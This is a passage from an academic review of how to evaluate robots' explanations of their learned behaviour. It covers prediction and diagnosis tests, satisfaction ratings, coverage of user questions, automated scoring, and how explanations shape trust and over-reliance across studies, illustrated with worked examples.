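Love and colleagues report that the reason significantly improved predictions and that the extra sentence cancelled the benefit. They suggest that the extra sentence gave people too much to take in, or made them think the robot had really wanted to talk to someone else. This is surprising because the extra sentence contained exactly the kind of information the question asked about.

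The explanation group scored only 0.17 higher than the control group on average, and the difference has a standard error of about 0.23, given the size of the groups and how much scores varied between people. A simple comparison of the averages would not be significant, so the reported significance depends on the regression model. Each person also answered only one question. Asking more would have given a steadier score, but fewer passers-by might have stayed to finish.

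The study is still a valuable model for testing a generator because its participants were the people the robot had tried to greet, and nobody had picked out the best explanations for them to read. The researchers also excluded 23 people who had used the robot before and might already have worked out its rules.

### Finding the fault

A person who can predict a robot may still be unable to repair it. In a diagnosis test, people see a failure and name its cause, its remedy or both. The researcher can subtract their accuracy without explanations from their accuracy with them, as for simulatability. If some faults are more common than others, the F1 score that Das and colleagues used is fairer:

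F1 = 2 × hits / (2 × hits + false alarms + misses)

Suppose an object is hidden in four of 12 failures. A participant gives "hidden" as the cause six times and is right three times. She has three hits, three false alarms and one miss, so her score for this fault is 6 / (6 + 3 + 1) = 0.6.

A multiple-choice test of understanding is too easy if the explanation contains the same words as the correct option. Someone who reads "the object is hidden from view" can tick "hidden object" without understanding the explanation. Researchers can avoid this by asking how to fix the problem, or by taking the explanations away before the test.

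In *ACTER*, Gajcin and Dusparic (2024) showed 60 people ten crashes of a simulated car, with explanations. One group's explanations identified which of the car's earlier actions to change and what it should have done instead, while the other group's identified only the action to change. Everyone then saw new crashes without explanations and had to identify the action to change and a way to prevent the crash. This design tests what people have learned about the car, which is what a maintenance engineer needs. A test with the explanation still in view shows whether people can apply it to one failure, as a user standing beside a stuck robot needs to do.

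To make answers easy to mark, Gajcin and Dusparic selected crashes that only one alternative sequence of actions would have prevented. But their program found an average of more than two ways to prevent each crash. A researcher with a simulator could instead accept any remedy that works in the simulator. She should also test faults that the explainer was not built to recognise, because its users will meet those too.

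### Asking people whether they are satisfied

A satisfaction questionnaire contains statements such as "This explanation is detailed enough", which people rate from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The score is the average rating. For negative statements, the researcher first subtracts the rating from 6, so a 5 for "The explanation confused me" counts as 1. The questionnaire takes a few minutes and shows whether people find the explanations tiresome, in which case they may stop reading them.

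A hypothetical test of the delivery robot illustrates how misleading readers' satisfaction can be. The robot has learned to go round the far end when it is carrying a parcel and the floor is shiny, regardless of the furniture. The engineer, who doesn't know this, writes, "I went round to stay clear of a chair." A program that has analysed the log generates, "I go round when the floor is shiny and I am carrying a parcel." One group reads the engineer's explanation, a second reads the program's, and a third reads neither. All three groups then predict the robot's route in four new situations in which it is carrying a parcel. Readers who apply their explanation consistently will make the following predictions.

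| Floor | Chair near the gap | Hand-written explanation | Generated explanation | What the robot does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shiny | Yes | Far end | Far end | Far end |
| Shiny | No | Gap | Far end | Far end |
| Dull | Yes | Far end | Gap | Gap |
| Dull | No | Gap | Gap | Gap |

Readers of the hand-written explanation correctly predict what the robot will do in two situations out of four, and readers of the generated one do so in all four. People with no explanation expect the robot to go round again, and they are also right in two. The gain is therefore 50% − 50% = 0 for the hand-written explanation and 100% − 50% = 50 percentage points for the generated one. But people rate their satisfaction with the hand-written explanation at 4.4 out of 5 and with the generated one at 2.8, because they find it sensible to avoid a chair and absurd to avoid a shiny floor.

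If the engineer had tested only the top and bottom rows, both explanations would have scored 100%. To tell them apart, she has to include situations where they lead to different predictions.

An explanation can improve people's understanding without making them more satisfied. Huber and colleagues trained three agents to play Pacman for different rewards and asked 81 people which object in the game mattered most to each agent. People who saw the generated scenes identified 1.65 of the three objects on average, compared with 0.80 for people who saw only the original scenes. Yet their satisfaction ratings were clearly lower (a one-sided test of whether they were higher gave *p* = 0.996). Some participants complained about visual flaws in the generated scenes, and the extra effort of comparing pictures may also have annoyed them.

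### Checking that the generator covers what people ask

All these tests start from an explanation that somebody has chosen to test, so a generator may do well on them and still be unable to answer most of its users' questions. Wachowiak, Coles and colleagues (2025), in *What Questions Should Robots Be Able to Answer?*, collected 1,893 questions that can reveal such gaps. They showed 100 people videos and written reports of robots doing housework, and asked them what they would want the robot to be able to answer. They sorted the questions into 12 categories and 70 subcategories. The last column of the table follows their advice for abilities, performance and surroundings, and extends it to the other categories.

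| Category | Share of questions | Example | What the robot needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Details of the task | 21.4% | "What temperature did you cook the food at?" | A log of actions, objects and settings |
| Abilities | 12.6% | "Can you do that faster?" | A list of abilities, or a model that predicts them |
| Its own performance | 10.7% | "Is it cooked enough to be safe to eat?" | A standard to compare the result with |
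| Why | 9.8% | "Why did you put the eggs in the fridge?" | The reason and the rejected alternatives |
| Surroundings | 8.1% | "Was the cat afraid of you?" | Observations recorded during the task |
| Time | 6.5% | "How long did it take you to tidy the room?" | Times in the log |
| How it knew | 6.4% | "How does the robot know when the food is ready to be served?" | The source of each belief |
| Beliefs and feelings | 6.2% | "Did you enjoy the task?" | Its beliefs, and a policy on questions about feelings |
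| Possible problems | 6.1% | "What happens if you drop a piece of clothing?" | A way to simulate the policy |
| How it decided | 5.4% | "How did you pick the lunchbox items?" | A record of the decision procedure |
| Future actions | 4.3% | "Will you dry the dishes after washing them?" | The current plan |
| Technical details | 2.7% | "Do you need to be charged?" | Hardware and software status |

An engineer can draw ten questions from each category, adapt them to her robot and put them to the generator. She marks each answer as correct, false or a report that the robot has no record. To estimate coverage, she multiplies each category's share by its proportion of correct answers and adds the results.

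If the delivery robot's generator can use only the planner's record, it could answer at most the questions about why the robot acted, how it decided and what it will do next, which make up 9.8 + 5.4 + 4.3 = 19.5% of the total. With a timed log of events, it could also answer questions about time and the details of the task, raising the limit to 47.4%. Whoever tests the generator should report false answers separately, because a language model that guesses may get a few more questions right while misleading people on many others.

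Importance, as well as frequency, can guide what to add next. Participants also rated how important each question was from 1 to 5. Questions about possible problems were fairly rare but had the highest average rating, 4.01. Why-questions, which most research on robot explanations deals with, averaged 3.58, and questions about beliefs and feelings averaged 3.53. About two-thirds of the questions about possible problems took the form "What if...?". A robot with a planner could answer many of these by running the planner on the imagined situation.

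The share of each type of question would be different for another robot. Task details accounted for 36% of the questions about written reports but 16% of those about videos, because people who had watched the robot already knew much of what it had done. People with little experience of robots asked about such details more often than people with more experience. The videos were short and mostly showed robots succeeding, so the collection probably under-represents questions about failures. Wachowiak and colleagues suggest that people may ask different questions once they know a robot well. An engineer could start with these questions and replace them with questions from her own users as she collects them.

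### Scoring explanations without people

Testing with people is slow, so researchers often score explanations with a program. One approach is to count the words a generated explanation shares with a hand-written reference. Like the similarity score in the ontology study, this count can't detect a false statement made of the right words. It also penalises true explanations that are worded differently. If the reference is "I went round because the floor was shiny", the equally true "Polished surfaces make me take the long way" shares only the word "the" with it. The measure also treats the reference as correct. In the invented test, a generator that copied the engineer's sentence about the chair would get the top score for repeating her mistake. Das and colleagues could reasonably count exact matches because they had arranged each failure and knew that their reference was true.

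Another approach is to have a language model stand in for the user. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) trains a second model on the explanations and measures how well it predicts the original model's behaviour. The paper defends this approach by citing earlier evidence that such scores correlate with people's judgements of how useful explanations are. But the second model has the same architecture as the original, so it may benefit from patterns that would mean nothing to a human user.

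Hong and Roth directly compared people with language models. Explanations raised the average score of their stronger model by about 15 percentage points, that of their weaker model by about 30, and that of people by two. On the questions that people had also answered, the models' predictions matched people's about 60% of the time, while random guessing would match them about 50% of the time.

Much of the models' gain came from answering more questions. Unlike people, the models could decline to predict, which the researchers counted as a wrong answer. In one condition, explanations raised the stronger model's overall score from 49% to 69%, mainly because it answered 80% of the questions instead of 59%. Its accuracy on the questions it answered rose only from 83% to 87%.

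A language model may also predict correctly by working out from the situation alone what the robot will do, which *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) describes as bypassing the explanation. Its success is then no evidence of the explanation's quality. The engineer can check for this by swapping in an explanation of some other decision. If the model's accuracy stays the same, she should ignore its score. Even if the accuracy drops, the model is best used to narrow 200 draft explanations down to the five that she will test on people.

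## How explanations affect trust in robots that learn

Designers often want robots to explain themselves to gain people's trust, but people can trust a robot more and still make worse decisions. Suppose a robot makes 100 recommendations, 80 right and 20 wrong. One group of users reads persuasive explanations, and another reads explanations that are easy to check. Users decide correctly when they follow a right recommendation or ignore a wrong one.

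| | Persuasive explanations | Checkable explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Right recommendations followed | 76 of 80 | 72 of 80 |
| Wrong recommendations followed | 15 of 20 | 6 of 20 |
| All recommendations followed | 91 | 78 |
| Correct decisions | 76 + 5 = 81 | 72 + 14 = 86 |

The persuasive explanations produce more compliance, but their readers make only one more correct decision than the 80 they would make by always obeying the robot. Readers of the checkable explanations ignore four more right recommendations than readers of the persuasive ones, but follow nine fewer wrong ones. The checkable explanations therefore lead to less harm overall, unless ignoring a right recommendation does more than 9/4 = 2.25 times as much harm as following a wrong one. This can be the case if the robot patrols for fires, because ignoring a real fire does far more harm than leaving the building for a false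 alarm.

Over-reliance usually means following a machine when it is wrong or giving it a task it should not have. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) points out that people may rely on a machine to save time or effort, not only because they trust it.

Sanneman and Shah (2020), in *Trust Considerations for Explainable Robots*, recommend measuring trust and behaviour together to check whether trust is calibrated. They also distinguish overall trust in a robot from "local trust", which is trust in it for a particular job. Their example is a partly self-driving car trained mostly on highways, which its driver should trust more on highways than in a city. Local trust is especially important for learned policies, because a robot may perform badly in situations where it had little training data, and its users have never seen that data.

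### A robot that learned to open medicine bottles

In *A tale of two explanations*, Edmonds, Gao and colleagues (2019) tested how different explanations affect trust in a robot that had learned from people. They recorded 64 demonstrations of people opening three kinds of medicine bottle while wearing a glove with force sensors. A program used the order of the actions to derive a grammar, a set of rules for which sequences of grasping, pushing, twisting and pulling are likely to open a bottle. A neural network learned to choose the next action based on the forces on the robot's gripper. The robot opened bottles significantly more often with the grammar and the network combined than with either alone.

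The researchers then showed videos of the robot to 150 students in five groups of 30. Everyone saw the same two attempts to open the same bottle, one successful and one not, and four groups also received an explanation. Participants rated from 0 to 100 how far they trusted the robot's ability to open a medicine bottle. They then watched a new attempt without an explanation and repeatedly predicted the robot's next action from a list of eight. The table compares each explanation with the video alone.

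| Explanation | Who or what produced it | Trust | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| The robot's planned actions, updated as it moved | Program, from the grammar | Higher (*p* = 0.027) | Better (*p* = 0.004) |
| The forces on its gripper, shown in colour | Program, from the force data | No clear difference | No clear difference |
| Both displays | Program | Higher (*p* = 0.019) | Better (*p* = 0.002) |
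| A written summary after the video | The researchers, from the robot's action plan | No clear difference | Better (*p* = 0.036) |

The summary explained why the robot had succeeded or failed, but reading it did not make people trust the robot more than watching the robot did. Edmonds and colleagues conclude that such summaries are not an effective way to gain trust. But the people who read the summary had seen the robot fail in one of two attempts, so they had no obvious reason to trust it more. They did predict the robot's behaviour better, which is arguably the purpose of an explanation. The researchers treat accurate prediction as a second measure of trust, but it is really a test of simulatability, which can improve without an increase in trust, as it did here.

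It is also unclear whether the displays made people's trust more accurate. The robot had attempted each bottle 31 times, so the researchers knew how often it succeeded, but they compared the groups' ratings with each other rather than with its success rate. If the robot had opened a bottle in 20 of 31 attempts (65%), a display that raised the average rating from 65 to 75 would have made people's trust less accurate.

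The results for prediction are more secure than those for trust. Five groups allow ten pairwise comparisons, and the more comparisons researchers make, the more likely they are to find a difference by chance. A strict correction would require *p* to be below 0.005, and only the two prediction results in the table with *p*-values of 0.002 and 0.004 would pass. The written summary was also shorter than the displays and came after the action instead of during it, so the study can't show that people distrust text or that a program explains better than a person.

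The display that raised trust listed the robot's actions but left out the forces it needed to apply. The force network alone did better than the grammar alone on the bottle that opens only when pinched in the right places, yet the force display did not clearly raise trust. Edmonds and colleagues suggest that engineers include components that gain people's trust alongside those that make the robot perform well. This advice is risky because someone who trusts a robot after seeing a list of its actions has learned nothing about the forces that decide whether it can open the harder bottles.

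### A board-game robot with borrowed reasons

In Ambsdorf and colleagues' study, two simulated humanoid robots played Ultimate Tic-tac-toe, in which nine small boards make up one large one. Both chose their moves with a neural network that the researchers had trained by reinforcement learning over 80,000 games. One robot only announced its moves, while the other also justified them, for example by pointing out that it had stopped its opponent from winning a small board. A program produced these justifications by applying 12 hand-written rules to the board and the chosen move, without using the network.

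The study had 92 participants, including a control group of 31 who saw two robots that only announced their moves. Each person watched three clips, in which each robot made three moves, and bet on the winner of each game. Afterwards they rated both robots.

People found the explaining robots more human-like. They also found them more lively than the blue robots that only announced their moves, though not clearly more lively than the red ones. The explaining robots may have given this impression simply because they talked more. Ratings of intelligence, safety and competence did not differ significantly. In the groups where one robot explained itself, that robot received 90 of the 183 bets, about half. Colour seems to have mattered at least as much as explanations. In the control group, the red robot received 57 of 93 bets although both robots behaved the same way.

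The researchers were surprised that explanations did not make the robot seem more competent. But both robots used the same network, so a higher competence rating would have been unjustified. The study could also have missed a modest effect, because each group had only about 30 people.

The study can't show much about explaining learned behaviour because the justifications, like the Frogger rationales, would have been the same for any player that made the same moves. The results show the effect of giving people a plausible commentary on a game. To study explanations of a learned policy, researchers would need to compare faithful and unfaithful explanations of the moves and test how well people predict the robot's play in a new position.

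### Explanations with nothing in them

Some researchers have used placebic explanations, which have the form of an explanation but contain no useful information. For example, an office robot might say, "I went round the table because that was the route I selected."

*Beyond Satisfaction* (2025) reviews several experiments on placebic explanations, which look like explanations but give no useful information. Most of the experiments used AI programs, not robots. In one, real and placebic explanations both made a system seem more trustworthy. In another, people agreed with an AI classifier much more often when it gave placebic explanations than when it gave none. A third found that placebic explanations raised trust when people thought they came from a human, but not when they thought they came from a machine. It is hard to guess which result would apply to a humanoid robot with a pleasant voice.

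Performance tests can show the difference that trust ratings don't show. In earlier research by the same team, online workers learned to solve chess puzzles with help from an AI assistant. Those given explanations they could act on did significantly better in later tests than those given placebic ones.

Empty explanations do not always fool people. *How model accuracy and explanation fidelity influence user trust* (2019) describes an experiment with three text-classifying programs of different accuracy, each tested with faithful explanations, random ones or none. Explanations did not raise reported trust in any of the programs, and lowered it for the most accurate, which was right 97% of the time. Nobody was fooled by the program that was right 3% of the time, whatever its explanations. With the program that was right 76% of the time, people's behaviour showed the most trust when the explanations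 were faithful and the most mistrust when they were random. Empty explanations are probably most dangerous when people have little chance to see a machine fail.

### When explanations increase over-reliance

An informative explanation can also cause over-reliance if people respond to its presence rather than its content. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) cites a study in which people took explanations as "a general signal of competence" and relied on the AI too much. When the AI was wrong, people did best with the kinds of explanation they liked and trusted least. The paper also cites neuroradiology research in which detailed, fluent explanations from a language model led people to defer to wrong recommendations.

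*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) reports a similar pattern for answers from a language model. After each question, participants rated whether the explanation had helped them understand how the model reached its answer. The model's own reasoning text scored lowest of all the kinds of explanation, rated helpful in only 56.5% of cases. Supporting arguments generated afterwards and independently scored highest, although they could not have revealed how the model reached its answer. The more an explanation convinced people that an answer was right, the worse they were at noticing wrong answers.

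Experiments with robots are less common. In *Who Should I Believe?* (2025), a family healthcare robot contradicts a person's memory, and participants decide which to believe. They tended to side with the robot, most often assuming that the person had forgotten or overlooked something, whether the robot's communication was low or high in transparency. The researchers call this over-trust and suggest that accepting what a robot says is easier than questioning it. The label is slightly unfair, since a robot's record may be better than a person's memory, but a transparent robot should at least have helped participants tell when it wasn't.

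### When an explanation makes errors easier to catch

These results count against explanations that users cannot check. If the office robot says, "I went round because there is a chair in the gap", the receptionist can look for the chair, but if it says, "I chose the safest route", he would have to work out the risks himself.

The simulated scout with a faulty camera is the best example among robots, because its explanations seem to have helped people ignore its wrong recommendations. *My Actions Speak Louder Than Your Words* (2023) also reports that, in a scouting task of the same design, better explanations were associated with better decisions when the robot was unreliable.

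The value of checking depends on two rates. Let *h* be the share of wrong recommendations for which the stated reason looks false, and *f* the share of right recommendations for which it looks false. If users follow the robot only when the reason looks true, and the robot is right 80 times in 100, the number of correct decisions is

80 × (1 − *f*) + 20 × *h*

With *f* = 10% and *h* = 70%, this gives 72 + 14 = 86, the same as for the checkable explanations in the first table. Someone who always obeyed would be right 80 times, so checking helps only if 20*h* is greater than 80*f*, or *h* is more than four times *f*.

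Faithfulness affects both rates. Suppose the office robot makes a good detour because of the shiny floor, but a language model attributes the detour to a chair that isn't there. The receptionist looks, sees no chair and concludes that the robot made a mistake. The false reason has made him reject a right decision, which raises *f*. A false reason can also lower *h* if it mentions something that really is in the room.

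A designer can also have the explanation point out possible errors. In the experiments on language-model answers, explanations that argued both for and against an answer worked best. People found them helpful in 72.4% of cases, and within those cases they judged answers most accurately and trusted the fewest wrong ones. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) cites earlier studies in which giving people reasons to doubt an AI's answer reduced over-reliance, compared with ordinary supporting explanations. It proposes giving such reasons when a user's trust is high and supporting explanations when it is low. A robot could do something similar by saying, "I think the gap is free, but my camera often misses glass chairs." *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* recommends involving users in the reasoning, for instance by asking them why a recommendation might be wrong before they can accept it. This would make sense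 before a robot enters a dangerous building, but it would be too tiresome to repeat for every parcel.

### When the robot's ability changes

A learning robot may get better or worse, so users have to keep revising how far they trust it, whereas they can settle this once for a robot that never changes. Even a good habit of checking the robot's work can become unsuitable as the robot changes.

Suppose further training makes the robot right 95 times in 100, while *f* and *h* stay at 10% and 70%. Users who go on checking as before will be right 95 × 0.9 + 5 × 0.7 = 89 times, which is six fewer than if they always obeyed, whereas before the training checking gave them six more. The check would be worth acting on only if it cast doubt on wrong recommendations at more than 19 times the rate it did on right ones. The users should either check more carefully or override the robot less, unless its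 remaining mistakes are especially harmful.

The opposite case is more dangerous. Last week, the office robot correctly told the receptionist that it notices 95% of the chairs in its way. Then the engineer retrained it, and it now notices only half of them. If the receptionist gives last week's statement as much weight as 100 encounters he has seen for himself, his estimate after *n* further encounters will be about

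(95 + 0.5*n*) / (100 + *n*)

After ten encounters, five of them collisions, he still believes that the robot notices 91% of chairs. His estimate doesn't fall to 70% until he has seen 125 encounters. Without last week's explanation, he would have had less reason to trust the robot and would have noticed the problem sooner. He wasn't foolish to believe the explanation, because it was true when he heard it.

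Telling him that the robot had been retrained would help him more than giving him a better-worded reason. He might then give the old figure the weight of only ten encounters. His estimate would be (9.5 + 0.5*n*) / (10 + *n*), which falls to 70% after about 13 encounters. A statement about performance should therefore include the date of the test and whether the robot has changed since. Sanneman and Shah suggest that robots should also report how good they are at explaining themselves. This would be especially useful after retraining.

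Good explanations may also lead people to stop asking for more. *Why Trust in AI May Be Inevitable* (2025) argues that people use trust as a substitute for explanation, and that if a language model gains their trust with facile explanations now, they may ask it for fewer later. The argument is theoretical, but if it is right, the receptionist will be least likely to ask why the robot took the gap when the robot's answer would have changed.

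Not all users revise their trust as these formulas predict. *Clustering Trust Dynamics in a Human-Robot Sequential Decision-Making Task* sorted the participants in an experiment into Bayesian decision makers, oscillators and disbelievers, according to how their trust changed from moment to moment. A graph of average trust combines all three groups, so it may not match any one person's trust.

### Trust over repeated sessions

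*Continual Learning through Human-Robot Interaction* (Ayub, De Francesco and colleagues, 2023) studied people's trust in a robot that was actually learning. Sixty participants each taught it 25 household objects over five sessions, about six days apart on average. In each session, they showed the robot five objects, typed in the objects' names and then asked it to point to objects from that session or earlier ones.

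The robot used only one of three learning methods with each participant. The simplest method trained the robot's network only on the newest objects, so it tended to forget the older ones. The table shows roughly how many of the requested objects the robot found with this method, and its average score on a trust questionnaire, from 1 to 5.

| Session | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
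| Objects found | 50% | 30% | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| Trust | 2.52 | 1.92 | 1.66 | 1.75 | 1.51 |

People noticed the decline and adjusted, but they were less responsive to a smaller one. Another version stored all its old pictures and retrained on them each time. It found about 60% of objects in the first two sessions and 45% from the third on, but trust in it did not change significantly. A third version, designed to learn from a few examples without forgetting, consistently found about 50%. Trust in that robot was significantly lower than at the start in only one session, when it fell from 3.07 to 2.63. Accuracy varied greatly between participants, which made small changes hard for both them and the researchers to detect.

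The robot announced what it was doing but did not explain its mistakes. For the forgetful version, one sentence might have been enough to explain them: "I know today's objects, but I may have forgotten the older ones." Participants would then have known which objects to ask for. Those who mostly asked for new objects found this robot about as accurate as the one designed not to forget. Two people could therefore be right to trust the same robot to different degrees, depending on what they used it for. A single trust score can't show whether each person's trust suited their use of the robot.

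Trust also depends on the user's part in the training. In *Interactive Human-Robot Teaching Recovers and Builds Trust, Even With Imperfect Learners* (Chi and Malle, 2024), people either taught or supervised a virtual robot learning how to behave in a healthcare setting. Over 15 trials, the robot went from making many mistakes to almost none. Teachers lost less trust at the beginning than supervisors did, and took more of the credit for the improvement. Their trust in the robot's performance on additional tasks also increased. This held even when the robot learned slowly.

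The researchers controlled the robot's progress, so the teachers' extra trust came from their role. This trust may be useful if it keeps people from giving up on a robot too early. But teaching a robot one task gives little evidence that it can do another, and someone who feels responsible for its success may be slow to see its limits. Teachers can still lose trust, as Ayub and colleagues' participants did in the robot that kept forgetting what they had taught it.

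### How long an explanation's effect lasts

An explanation may matter most before people have seen much of the robot. In *Impact of Explanation on Trust of a Novel Mobile Robot*, Rosenthal and Carter (2020) asked 60 people to play the video game Snake while monitoring a small robot as it crossed a large map. They had to press a button if the robot entered a certain kind of square. Half were also told that the robot's program was meant to avoid those squares. Each person watched three trips, each on a different map. The researchers changed the coloured tape on the robot's back between trips to make it look like three different robots.

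On the first two maps, people who had heard the explanation played more actively and lost the game less often, which suggests that they spent less attention on the robot. They were no slower to report its errors. By the third map, the difference had disappeared. The individual comparisons were not quite significant, and everyone saw the maps in the same order, so the third map itself may have contributed to this. In the questionnaires, reported trust fell when the robot made an error, but it did not depend on whether people had heard the explanation.

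The explanation affected how people interpreted errors. They gave the highest malfunction ratings when they had heard that the robot was supposed to avoid a square and then saw it enter that square. A robot's stated aim gives people a standard for judging its behaviour, even if the statement doesn't explain how the robot decides.

This robot did not learn, and its explanation never changed. A major retraining could make a familiar robot unfamiliar again, and an explanation might then regain its effect, whether good or bad. Testing this would require changing a robot's ability while it was explaining itself, which none of these three studies of repeated interaction reports doing. In one possible experiment, a robot would be right 80% of the time for 50 recommendations and then 50% of the time for another 50. One group of users would keep receiving the old explanations, another would receive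 updated ones, and a third would receive none.

The researchers could ask one question about trust at regular intervals and save the long questionnaire for the end of each half. *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* (2026), a study of programs that reason with beliefs, desires and intentions, used a similar arrangement with scenarios about a pancake-making robot and another autonomous system. The most important measure would be how many of the 25 wrong recommendations in the second half each group followed. The experiment should also include a robot that improves from 50% to 80%, since it is also a mistake for users to keep overriding a robot after it has learned its job.
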